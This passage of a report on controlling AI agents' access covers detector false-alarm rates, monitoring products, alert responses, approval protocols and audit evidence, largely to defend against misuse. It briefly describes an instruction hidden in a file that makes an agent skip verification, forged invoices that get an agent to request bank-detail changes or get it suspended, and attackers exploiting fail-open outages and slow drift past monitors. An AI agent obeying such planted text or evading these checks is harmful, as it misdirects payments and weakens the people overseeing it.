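where r is the recall, p the share of calls that are wrong and f the false-positive rate. Half the alerts are true when f(1 − p) equals rp. Here that requires a false-positive rate of about 0.9 in a million, or 0.00009 per cent, which is about 1,100 times lower than the detector's. Perfect recall would help far less, since it would add only three true alerts a day.

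People who judge a detector by its accuracy and forget how rare the problem is commit the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson applied the idea to a small computer network that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be true, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond. He also predicted that faster computers would make the problem worse, because they would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions.

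*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) gave further reasons why machine learning was rarely used in real network monitoring. Normal traffic varies enormously, errors have serious consequences, and detecting unusual activity does not establish that it is harmful. All three reasons apply to agents. For example, an unfamiliar sequence of calls may be an attack, a clumsy solution or a good new one.

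### Scoring whole sessions

The company can reduce false alerts by scoring calls in groups. The table is based on the assumptions that the detector keeps the same error rates and that each wrong call falls in a different group.

| What the detector scores | Number per day | False alerts per day | True alerts per day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single calls | 28,800,000 | 28,800 | 26 | 0.09% |
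| Tasks of ten calls | 2,880,000 | 2,880 | 26 | 0.9% |
| Half-hour sessions of 600 calls | 48,000 | 48 | 26 | 35% |

A team of two could investigate 74 alerts a day, but the detector's error rates would probably rise, because one wrong call is harder to find among 600 than among ten. The detector also has to judge each session as a whole. If it scored each call separately and flagged a session whenever any call looked suspicious, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per call would flag about 45 per cent of the harmless sessions.

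Longer sessions also delay the alert. After half an hour, the accounts-payable agent may have made 60 payments. Unless the payments wait in a queue, session scores are therefore better for deciding whether an agent should keep its authority than for stopping a particular call.

Waiting for more evidence can also reduce false alerts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It analyses policies based on waiting times. A simpler version is to require alerts from two detectors. If both had the error rates above and their mistakes were independent, the company would get about 23 true and 29 false alerts a day from single calls. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because both would flag the last day of the quarter as unusual.

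### Measurements on agents

Published false-positive rates for agent activity are far higher than the company needs. Liu and colleagues tested their detector on the hospital agent and on one that submits purchase requests. Judging by their precision and recall figures, it wrongly flagged 1 to 36 per cent of harmless runs, depending on the agent and on the language model inside the detector. With DeepSeek-V3, it caught 96 per cent of the abnormal hospital runs and flagged about 3 per cent of the harmless ones. The company runs 2.88 million ten-call tasks a day, so even a 1 per cent rate would produce 28,800 false alerts daily.

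The team also tried the detector at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. It caught 132 of 140 planted departures from the usual sequence. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. The team gives no false-positive rate for this trial.

Advani's figures imply that his detector flagged about 5 per cent of harmless runs. It took 32 milliseconds per run, compared with more than half a second for the language models he tested as judges. OpenAI's GPT-5 created the abnormal runs by inserting wrong steps into normal ones, so they may differ from real failures. The detector caught 86 and 92 per cent of failures in two outside datasets, but these contained no normal runs and so can't be used to measure false alarms. The detector did worse on runs of more than ten steps.

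*OpenClawBench* (2026) uses records of real agents at work. A small model trained to recognise five types of mistake, such as ignoring an error, recognised them better than GPT-5.4 without such training. This was true for the runs of every agent model tested. Many of these mistakes involve no misuse of permissions, so a company using this detector to control access would first have to decide which alerts should affect access.

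All three detectors were tested by the people who built them, so none of these results is independent. The tests also contain far more abnormal cases than a company would see. Half of the runs behind Liu and colleagues' main results were abnormal, so precision was much higher than it would be if one run in 100,000 were abnormal.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary computer logs. Language models explained real attacks fairly accurately but also flagged much harmless activity, apparently because they reacted strongly to odd names and high volumes. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute produces high volumes all day, so a model reviewing its logs could flag its normal activity.

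Small tests cannot show whether a detector is good enough. In *From Noise to Signal* (2026), the monitoring product OpenSearch raised no false alarms in 24 normal scenarios, though it missed 38 of 51 abnormal ones. With so few normal scenarios, its real false-alarm rate could still be around 12 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a company needs about three million harmless calls with no false alarms.

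The invented company's agents make that many calls in two and a half hours. To estimate the false-positive rate, the company can run the detector without letting it restrict any agent, and count the alerts. Almost every call is harmless, so the share flagged will be very close to the false-positive rate, and nobody has to label the calls. Recall is harder to measure because the company has to plant wrong actions and see how many the detector finds.

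### Microsoft's risk scores for agents

Microsoft sells a version of this approach in Entra ID Protection, for agents that have accounts in Entra Agent ID. The product builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and watches for these signs of risk:

- access to resources the agent doesn't usually use;
- more sign-ins than usual;
- failed attempts to reach resources the agent has no right to use;
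- a sign-in on behalf of a user whom Microsoft already considers risky;
- activity that matches known attack patterns;
- an administrator's confirmation that someone has compromised the agent.

All six detections are "offline", meaning that Microsoft calculates them after the activity, so they can restrict an agent's later access but cannot stop the call that caused the alert. They also depend mainly on sign-ins and access to resources. If the accounts-payable agent paid a forged invoice through its usual tool at its usual pace, it might show none of the behavioural signs.

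Administrators can set up a policy in the product to block agents with a high risk level. Microsoft warns that without one, agents' requests for tokens succeed by default. On another page, Microsoft rates the effect of this blocking on users as low because "legitimate agents are unaffected". That could be true only if the detector never gave a legitimate agent a high risk level, and Microsoft gives no error rates. In its general list of risk detections, Microsoft labels those for agents as a preview.

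### Five responses of increasing severity

A company can respond to an alert in several ways:

- **Log it.** The agent continues, and someone may look at the record later.
- **Narrow the agent's permissions.** For example, it may pay only suppliers it has paid before.
- **Require fresh approval.** A person has to approve the next payment.
- **Suspend the agent.** The decision point refuses all its calls until someone has investigated.
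- **Revoke its authority.** The agent loses its credentials and permissions, and someone has to grant them again.

Severe responses make sense only when an alert is likely to be true or a great deal is at stake. Let P be the probability that the alert is true, L the loss that the response would prevent and K the cost of responding to a false alert. The response is worthwhile when PL > (1 − P)K, or

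L > K(1 − P) / P.

The costs in the table are invented. The third column is for the detector above, where about one alert in 1,100 is true, and the last column is for a detector where half the alerts are true.

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Loss it must prevent at 0.09% true | Loss it must prevent at 50% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $0.01 | $11 | $0.01 |
| Narrow permissions | $2 | $2,200 | $2 |
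| Fresh approval | $5 | $5,600 | $5 |
| Suspend | $500 | $556,000 | $500 |
| Revoke | $2,000 | $2.2 million | $2,000 |

A single payment cannot exceed $10,000, so an alert from the weaker detector would not justify suspending the accounts-payable agent over one payment. It could justify asking for approval for a payment above $5,600. The company can start with a mild response and become stricter as evidence accumulates. But if a program finds that someone has changed the agent's instructions without permission, immediate suspension is reasonable because there is little doubt that something is wrong.

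*TrajAD* (2026) describes another way to recover from mistakes within a task. When the detector finds an anomalous step, it halts the run before the next step. The agent then returns to the point before the mistake and tries again, rather than restarting the whole task. This suits an agent that is reading files or drafting a report, but it could be dangerous after the agent has paid a supplier, because the second attempt might repeat the payment.

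### Asking a person to log in again

With *step-up authentication*, a system asks for a stronger or more recent login before it allows a sensitive action. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, the internet standard RFC 9470, define how a system makes this request. Suppose an agent works on behalf of the finance director and wants to pay a new supplier:

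1. The agent sends the payment request with its token.
2. The finance system refuses because the director last logged in six hours ago. It replies that it needs a login from the past five minutes.
3. The agent's software sends the director to the login page.
4. After the director logs in, the issuer creates a new token that records the time and method of the login.
5. The agent repeats its request with the new token, and the finance system accepts it.

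The agent cannot pass this check by renewing its token, because a renewed token keeps the time of the original login. If the director cannot meet the requirement, the issuer should return an error instead of another inadequate token, so that the agent doesn't keep trying.

A fresh login shows that the director is present, but not that she has approved this payment. She might log in to read her email. The company therefore needs a separate step that displays the supplier and the amount.

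*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), known as CIBA, is a standard for *out-of-band approval*, which means obtaining approval on another device, usually a phone. The agent's software sends a request to the identity provider, the service that manages logins, and names the person who should answer. The provider immediately returns a reference number and an expiry time, then contacts the person. Meanwhile, the software can check every few seconds whether the request is still pending, has been refused or has expired. If the person agrees, the software receives a token.

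The request can include a short message shown on both devices, so the person can match the prompt to the right transaction. For a payment, the company would also want to show the full details and make the token valid for that payment only. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a $300 invoice and use the token for a $9,000 one.

### When nobody is there to answer

Both standards assume that a person can log in or respond. The accounts-payable agent works under its own identity, so there may be nobody to respond if the finance system requests approval at 3 am. The agent should not approve its own request, since text that has misled it about a payment could also mislead it about the approval. Its developers may not be suitable approvers either, because they don't know whether the company owes the money.

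The company has to choose a person, a deputy and a deadline for each type of request in advance. In CIBA's example, a request expires after 120 seconds. If the employee on call usually takes ten minutes to respond, nearly every request will fail, so the company should ask for a longer expiry time.

It also has to decide what happens when the deadline passes. Most payments can wait until morning while the agent continues with other invoices. Some actions are more urgent. An agent that orders medicine for a hospital might need a small emergency allowance that it can use without approval, while larger orders go to a pharmacist. A model-based reviewer could handle minor cases overnight if its error rate is acceptable, but it cannot supply facts that only the owner knows.

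### Agents without a stable baseline

A detector needs enough past activity to establish what is normal. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey of security monitoring, lists scarce training data and logs that change after software updates among the problems of traditional detectors. Agents make both problems common, because an agent created for one task has no history, and one that receives a new model every week may behave differently after each change.

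The usual substitute for an agent's own baseline is a group baseline, built from agents that do similar work. This helps when a company that already runs 50 invoice agents adds another. But if the new agent handles the only subsidiary that buys in yen, the detector may flag every payment it makes. A personal assistant is harder still to baseline, because it may normally plan a trip one day and review a contract the next.

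Change records can prevent some false alerts. If the owner has registered a new task, the detector can treat new tools and suppliers as normal, and the company can use stricter fixed rules until the agent has built up a history. The year-end accruals, for example, look like an anomaly against a 90-day baseline, but the owner has registered January as the expected month. An alert with no matching change record deserves more attention.

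As with permissions derived from a task, the change records must come from someone entitled to assign the work, not from the agent or a document it has read.

### Slow drift

Most baselines have to adapt, or they would flag every lasting change forever. But an adaptive baseline can also adjust to abuse. In the invented company, a dishonest supplier receives $10,000 in the first week and raises its bills by 5 per cent every week. The detector raises an alert when a week's total is more than 50 per cent above the average of the previous four weeks. Each total is only about 13 per cent above that average, so the detector raises no alert. After a year the supplier receives more than $126,000 a week.

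A second, fixed baseline can catch this. If the company also compares each total with the total at the last authorisation and sets the limit at double that figure, it gets an alert after 15 weeks. An honest supplier whose business is growing would trigger the same alert, but the owner would have to confirm the new level only once.

Mistakes in the training data can also persist. In Liu and colleagues' method, new runs can add relations between tools but cannot remove earlier ones. If the log that the detector learns from includes an attack, the attack's sequence of calls may therefore count as normal until someone rebuilds the baseline from clean data.

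An administrator can cause a similar problem by marking an agent as safe in Microsoft's product, which tells the system not to flag similar activity in future. Administrators can instead dismiss the risk, which closes the case without changing the detector's sensitivity. Dismissal is safer when they are only fairly sure that an alert was false.

### Suspensions that cause harm

Wrongly suspending an agent that does essential work can cause harm. Suspending an agent that blocks stolen bank cards, for example, would let thieves keep using them. Before allowing automatic suspension, the company should know who or what will take over the work, and test the handover.

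Errors may also affect many agents at once. After an update to a shared tool, 300 of the 1,000 agents might make unusual calls within the same hour. A limit on automatic suspensions, say 20 an hour, would keep the company running while a person investigates. The same limit would help an attacker who had taken over 300 agents, so flagged agents that it leaves running should at least lose their riskiest permissions.

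Suspending only the permission in question often does less damage than suspending all of the agent's access. If the accounts-payable agent behaves strangely when it pays one supplier, the company can stop payments to that supplier and let the other invoices go through.

### Alerts that outsiders provoke

An outsider who wants to stop the agent could get it suspended without breaking into anything. A forged invoice that asks for a change of bank details might lead the agent to request that change. The access rule blocks the request, but if the detector counts refused requests, the agent's risk score rises. Twenty such invoices could trigger a suspension the day before the agent's biggest payments are due.

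The company should therefore address the source of the trouble where possible. It can quarantine all invoices from that sender and restrict the agent only if the strange behaviour continues. If the evidence suggests that someone has stolen the agent's credential, the company should revoke it, because quarantining invoices won't help.

Requests for approval are open to similar abuse. Bertocci and Campbell warn that a malicious server could use step-up challenges to trigger prompts. Fernandez and colleagues offer an optional defence in which the user must enter a secret code before a prompt can reach the phone. The software must not store this code, so an agent working alone could not supply it. For such agents, the company can instead limit prompts per hour and let only its own enforcement point request them.

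Even alerts that restrict nobody can be useful to an attacker. Axelsson mentions old advice that the best time to defeat a burglar alarm is during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms. An intruder could spend a week setting off harmless alerts before the real attempt. Grouping repeated alerts from one source into a single case makes this harder, as long as investigators still examine a few of the later alerts.

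## Responsibility, audit evidence and failure of the controls

With these checks running, the accounts-payable agent can work for months without anyone at the invented company reading its permissions. But the checks depend on decisions people made earlier. Someone wrote down what the agent is for, set the $10,000 limit, chose the 90-day usage window and named the person who answers requests at 3 am. If one of these decisions is wrong, the programs will apply it to every call.

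### Reviewing purposes and rules instead of permissions

The company can review these decisions on a schedule, as it used to review permissions.

| What people review | Example | Question | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Match invoices, schedule payments, post accruals | Does the company still want an agent to do this? | Head of accounts payable |
| Rule | Pay matched invoices up to $10,000 | Is the limit still right, and does the code match it? | Head of accounts payable and a developer |
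| Threshold | Alert when a supplier's weekly total doubles | How many true and false alerts did it produce? | Security team |
| Exception | Rent may exceed the limit | Does the reason still hold? | Whoever granted it |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Does this person understand the agent, and can she stop it? | Her manager |

These questions are easier for a manager to answer than whether to approve an entry like "supplier master: modify". Exceptions need the most attention because they accumulate. If each one has an expiry date, a forgotten exception will end instead of lasting for years.

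The new review doesn't necessarily save time. Suppose the company's 1,000 agents hold five permissions each and fall into 40 types. Each type has one purpose, five rules, one threshold, two exceptions and one owner, which makes 400 items to review. At ten minutes per item, the review takes about 67 hours. Reading all 5,000 permissions would take only 11 hours at the students' rate of eight seconds each, but 833 hours at ten minutes each. The new review gives the company more careful decisions than the eight-second reading, but each decision matters more, because a wrong rule affects 25 agents on average.

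*Agentic AI Reference Architecture*, an article from the identity vendor Entrust, recommends periodically confirming each agent's owner. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an agent without one. A procurement agent with no named sponsor reuses an old account with broad permissions. During a data "fix", it changes suppliers' bank details, and the finance system approves the changes automatically.

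### The old review as a backstop

A yearly review of individual permissions is still useful because it can find faults that the automated loop cannot. If developers give the agent an account in a warehouse system that the program has no connection to, the loop will never find that account, however often it runs. If each yearly review catches half of such faults, reviewers will find one after 365 × (1/0.5 − 1/2) = 548 days on average, by the formula used earlier. Without the review, the account could last as long as the warehouse system.

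The human review is a useful check only if it doesn't rely on the same records as the automated system. Administrators should export the permissions directly from each application, and reviewers should decide before they see the program's recommendation. If they see it first, they may approve everything because a computer has already checked it. To limit the work, the company can restrict this review to permissions that move money, disclose personal data or change other accounts' rights, except where a standard requires a full review at a fixed interval.

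### Decisions triggered by a date or an event

US federal agencies already combine automatic monitoring with human decisions. Under NIST's risk management framework (SP 800-37, 2018), a senior authorising official decides whether a system may operate and accepts the risk on the agency's behalf. Staff can prepare the evidence, but the official cannot delegate the decision. In *ongoing authorisation*, the official relies on regular monitoring results instead of a complete reassessment every few years. An agency can start this only once it has completed a full initial authorisation and has a working monitoring programme.

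The authorising official reviews a system again on a set date (a time-driven trigger) or after an important event (an event-driven trigger), such as a significant change to the system, a new threat or the arrival of a new authorising official. For the accounts-payable agent, these reviews might take place every quarter and after the changes of model, tool, owner or task that already prompt re-authorisation. The company needs the scheduled reviews as well because the program that reports events can break. If it stops reporting new tools, the official will still review the agent at the end of the quarter.

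NIST's guide to continuous monitoring, SP 800-137 (2011), uses "continuous" to mean that organisations should check each control often enough to support decisions about risk. One check may therefore run every minute and another once a year.

### Whether auditors accept automated evidence

FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, has begun to accept such evidence. Under its older process, a provider's security plan often ran to more than 800 pages, and assessments were annual. In March 2025 the programme launched a process called 20x. FedRAMP claimed that automated validation could continuously cover most of the assessment of a simple cloud service, and it set up a pilot to test this.

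Providers in FedRAMP 20x report measurements meant to show whether their protections work in practice, according to FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*. An early version of those rules required providers to describe which checks were automated, which were not, and how often each ran. Under FedRAMP's definitions, follow-up assessments cover only significant changes since the previous assessment.

Assessors must examine both the protection and the system that measures it, and FedRAMP warns that a standard point-in-time audit contract may not fit this work. At the invented company, an assessor taking this approach would look beyond a dashboard with 5,000 green ticks and ask how the program collects permissions, which applications it leaves out and what the dashboard displays when a connection fails. In the rules for the second pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* lets providers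 take an assessor's advice on improving their checks, unless this could compromise the assessor's objectivity.

FedRAMP published its final rules in June 2026 and opened the process to applicants in August, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reported seven certifications at the new entry level and one at Class C, which roughly matches the old "moderate" level, in addition to 26 limited certifications from the pilot. Nearly 100 more products were in progress. So one government programme accepts automated evidence for cloud services, but that doesn't oblige a payment-card assessor or a financial auditor to accept the same evidence. The number of certifications also doesn't show whether automated checks find more faults than the old paperwork did.

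Under AS 2201, the PCAOB's current standard for audits of internal control, a financial auditor can test a fully automated control once and use the result as a benchmark. In later years the auditor need not repeat the detailed test if the control hasn't changed and the company still has effective controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations.

This approach works well for the Cedar rule that limits payments, because the rule gives the same answer to the same request and any edit changes its fingerprint. It is poorly suited to a model-based reviewer, whose answers can vary and whose supplier can replace the model, as Anthropic did with auto mode's classifier in 2026. The company would have to keep testing such a reviewer on samples of its decisions.

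The company can also give the auditor evidence that the automated access review works by planting wrong permissions in test accounts. If it plants 20 and the review finds them all, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the review misses fewer than 14 per cent of faults of that type. This does not test for faults that nobody thought to plant. Before the company drops a manual review, it should agree with its auditor on what will replace it.

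### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST may eventually give companies and auditors a common reference. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invited comments until 2 April. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how agents could keep tamper-proof records of their actions, how to link each action to the human authorisation behind it, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The planned project covers agents inside organisations and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

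The paper drew more than 600 responses. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. SpruceID, an identity vendor, proposed giving each agent a lasting identity but only temporary capabilities, granted for a stated purpose, so that people could review the grant instead of every action. Writing for the password-management firm 1Password, DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) argue in *NIST and AI agents* that agent identity is a set of separate problems, from enrolment to authentication.

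NIST used the comments in two blog posts. The first, *Back to the Future*, criticises companies for letting agents use employees' credentials and for relying too heavily on human approval. The second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they include tracing every agent to whoever launched it, separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and recording each agent's actions in a trail that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten.

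The project was still at the planning stage on 10 November, when Galluzzo (2026), in the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, called the demonstration "planned". The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.) The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and accepts new ones on a rolling basis. It has not yet published the practice guide, which will include worked examples from its laboratories, so auditors cannot yet test a company against it.

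### What 3,000 correct actions prove

The company also needs to know how often its controls allow something they shouldn't. Suppose its staff pick 3,000 allowed actions at random from one day's log, investigate each one and find no errors. If the true share of wrong actions were p, the probability of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)^3000. This equals 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

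The company can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 0.1 per cent. But its 1,000 agents make 28.8 million calls a day, so a rate just under that limit would mean almost 28,800 wrong actions a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the company can't establish that from this sample. A single error in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent, or 45,500 wrong actions a day.

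The calculation also assumes that staff recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, a clean sample supports an upper limit of 0.2 per cent on the error rate, or 57,600 errors a day. At two minutes per action, checking the sample takes 100 hours, so staff have an incentive to hurry.

A general sample is almost useless for checking rare and dangerous actions. Suppose another agent maintains supplier records and makes 2,000 changes to bank details a day. A random sample of 3,000 from all 28.8 million calls would contain 0.2 of these changes on average, with an 81 per cent chance of containing none. The sample would therefore probably miss the fraud even if all 2,000 changes were fraudulent.

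The company should therefore sample these changes separately. If it investigates 300 of the 2,000 and finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 20 of that day's changes were wrong. Even that may be too many, because each wrong change could redirect a supplier's entire income. In that case, the company has to check more of the changes, or all of them. For the same reason, it should take separate samples of payments to new suppliers, actions under an exception and actions by recently changed agents.

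### Who may change the rules

The programs that govern agents have more power than any single agent. An intruder who can edit the payment rule can raise the limit for every payment, and one who controls the credential issuer can grant new permissions. A proxy that attaches credentials to agents' calls keeps those credentials away from the agents, but Vinay Thakker of KloudStax points out in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that it also concentrates authority. If the proxy attaches credentials to any request, a hijacked agent can misuse all of them.

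The usual protection is *separation of duties*, which means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. Thakker recommends it for agents that manage infrastructure. They may propose a change, but applying it requires a separate permission and the same review as a person's change. The invented company could divide changes to its access rules in this way:

1. A developer proposes the new rule.
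2. The head of accounts payable approves what it means, and a second developer approves the code.
3. A release program installs only the version that both of them approved.
4. The security team keeps the log of changes and has no right to edit the rules.

No agent may approve a change to rules that apply to it. The company also needs a quick way to recover when a faulty rule blocks every payment at 3 am and the approvers are asleep. An emergency account could let one administrator restore the previous version of the rule, but not write a new one. Any use of the account would alert two other people.

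A firm with a three-person IT department can't fill all these roles. It could instead have the finance director read every rule change the next morning, which would catch a bad change but not prevent it. Even in a large company, two approvals give little protection if neither approver reads the change. The company can test whether approvers do by occasionally submitting a change that is obviously wrong.

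### Logs that reveal tampering

Someone who misuses the governing system will want to hide it, so the log has to reveal later edits. A common method is to store a fingerprint with each record, computed from that record and the fingerprint before it:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ).

If an administrator alters record 500, the fingerprints of that record and every later one no longer match. But an administrator who controls the whole log can recompute all of them. The company can make this detectable by sending the latest fingerprint every hour to someone outside the administrator's control, such as its audit firm. Anyone who controls the log can then rewrite at most the last hour of records without detection, which for the accounts-payable agent is 1,200 calls.

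The fingerprints cannot show that a record was true when it was written, or that the log contains every action. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) advises companies to keep logs out of an agent's reach and to treat the agent's account of events as a claim, not as evidence. To look for missing records, the invented company can search the log for the decision behind each payment on its bank statement. A payment without a logged decision probably bypassed the enforcement point.

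### When the decision point stops working

If the decision point breaks down, the enforcement point can either let calls through without a decision (*failing open*) or block them (*failing closed*). If the accounts-payable agent would normally make 240 payments during a two-hour outage, failing open would let them all through without a decision, while failing closed would block them all.

| During the outage | Failing open | Failing closed |
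|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payments | All 240 go out unchecked | All 240 wait |
| A payment above $10,000 | Goes out | Waits |
| A change of bank details | Succeeds if the finance system accepts it | Fails |
| Reading invoices | Continues | Stops |

Let b be the average cost of delaying a payment, q the probability that a payment is one the rules would have stopped, and L the loss if it goes out. Failing closed is cheaper when

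qL > b.

If 2 per cent of payments fall due during the outage and each late one costs $50, b is $1 and failing closed costs $240. If the rules would have stopped one payment in 10,000 and each of those would have lost $10,000, qL is also $1, so failing open also costs $240.

But the payment limit doesn't work during the outage either. If a wrong payment could reach $500,000, qL rises to $50 and the expected loss to $12,000. An attacker who knows the system fails open may also cause the outage deliberately and have a forged invoice ready, which makes q much larger than usual. Payments and changes of bank details should therefore fail closed.

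Blocking the agent's payments during an outage is even less disruptive if the company releases them at midnight, because a two-hour outage in the afternoon then delays none of them. For an outage that lasts all day, the head of accounts payable needs a way to make the urgent payments by hand, which would be about 58 if 2 per cent of the 2,880 are urgent. The agent's access to invoices could fail open, since it can do little harm with them while it cannot pay, but an agent that reads medical files should lose access to them during an outage.

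The decision point can also keep running but give wrong answers, for example after someone installs the wrong version of the rules, and nobody notices because nothing stops. To catch this, the company can send two test requests a minute, one to pay a fictitious invoice of $9,999 and the other to pay one of $10,001. An alarm should go off if the decision point refuses the smaller payment or allows the larger. The finance system must recognise both requests as tests so that no money moves.

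### Who answers for a wrong payment

Suppose the agent pays a forged invoice for $9,000. The rule allowed the payment, the model-based reviewer approved it and no detector raised an alert. One objection to automated governance is that nobody is then answerable for the loss, whereas if a person approved each payment, at least the approver would be identifiable. The developer wrote the rule that the manager asked for, the manager never saw the invoice, and the vendor promised nothing about this case.

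Federal officials disagree about how much of this human involvement they can keep. At an event in October 2026, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies have the staff to involve a person at every step, and preferred restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

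Named owners of rules may be more accountable than reviewers who approve long lists. NIST warns that people who approve requests out of habit undermine the accountability that their approval should provide. The manager who kept one permission among the telecommunications provider's 71,464 decisions probably couldn't explain that choice a year later. By contrast, the head of accounts payable can explain why she set the limit at $10,000, and the record contains the date, her reasons and the number of payments the rule has allowed since.

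An agent that uses an employee's login undermines this record because its actions are logged as the employee's, as CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent?* points out. The OpenID Foundation (2026), in its response to a separate NIST request on agent security, calls the result an "accountability vacuum". Thakker recommends that an agent working for one person send both its own identity and that person's with every request. The agent can then do only what both are allowed to do, and the logs contain both names.

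Naming an owner can also do no more than assign blame in advance. This happens if, for example, the head of accounts payable is listed in the register but can't read the rule, doesn't receive the alerts and has no authority to switch the agent off. Felipe Fernandez of the security firm Fortinet Federal told the October event that the employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch". Owners also need enough time, because someone with 200 agents may confirm their purposes as carelessly as managers now confirm permissions.

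Neither side has much evidence. The studies of access reviews and approval prompts measured how often people made mistakes, not whether anyone had to answer for them, so they don't prove that the old system lacked accountability. Supporters of naming an owner for each rule have not shown that these owners make better decisions, or that companies hold them responsible when a rule fails. A company can at least test its own arrangements with an invented incident, such as the $9,000 payment. Its staff should be able to find out within an hour whose decision allowed the payment, what that person knew at the time and whether she had the power to decide otherwise.
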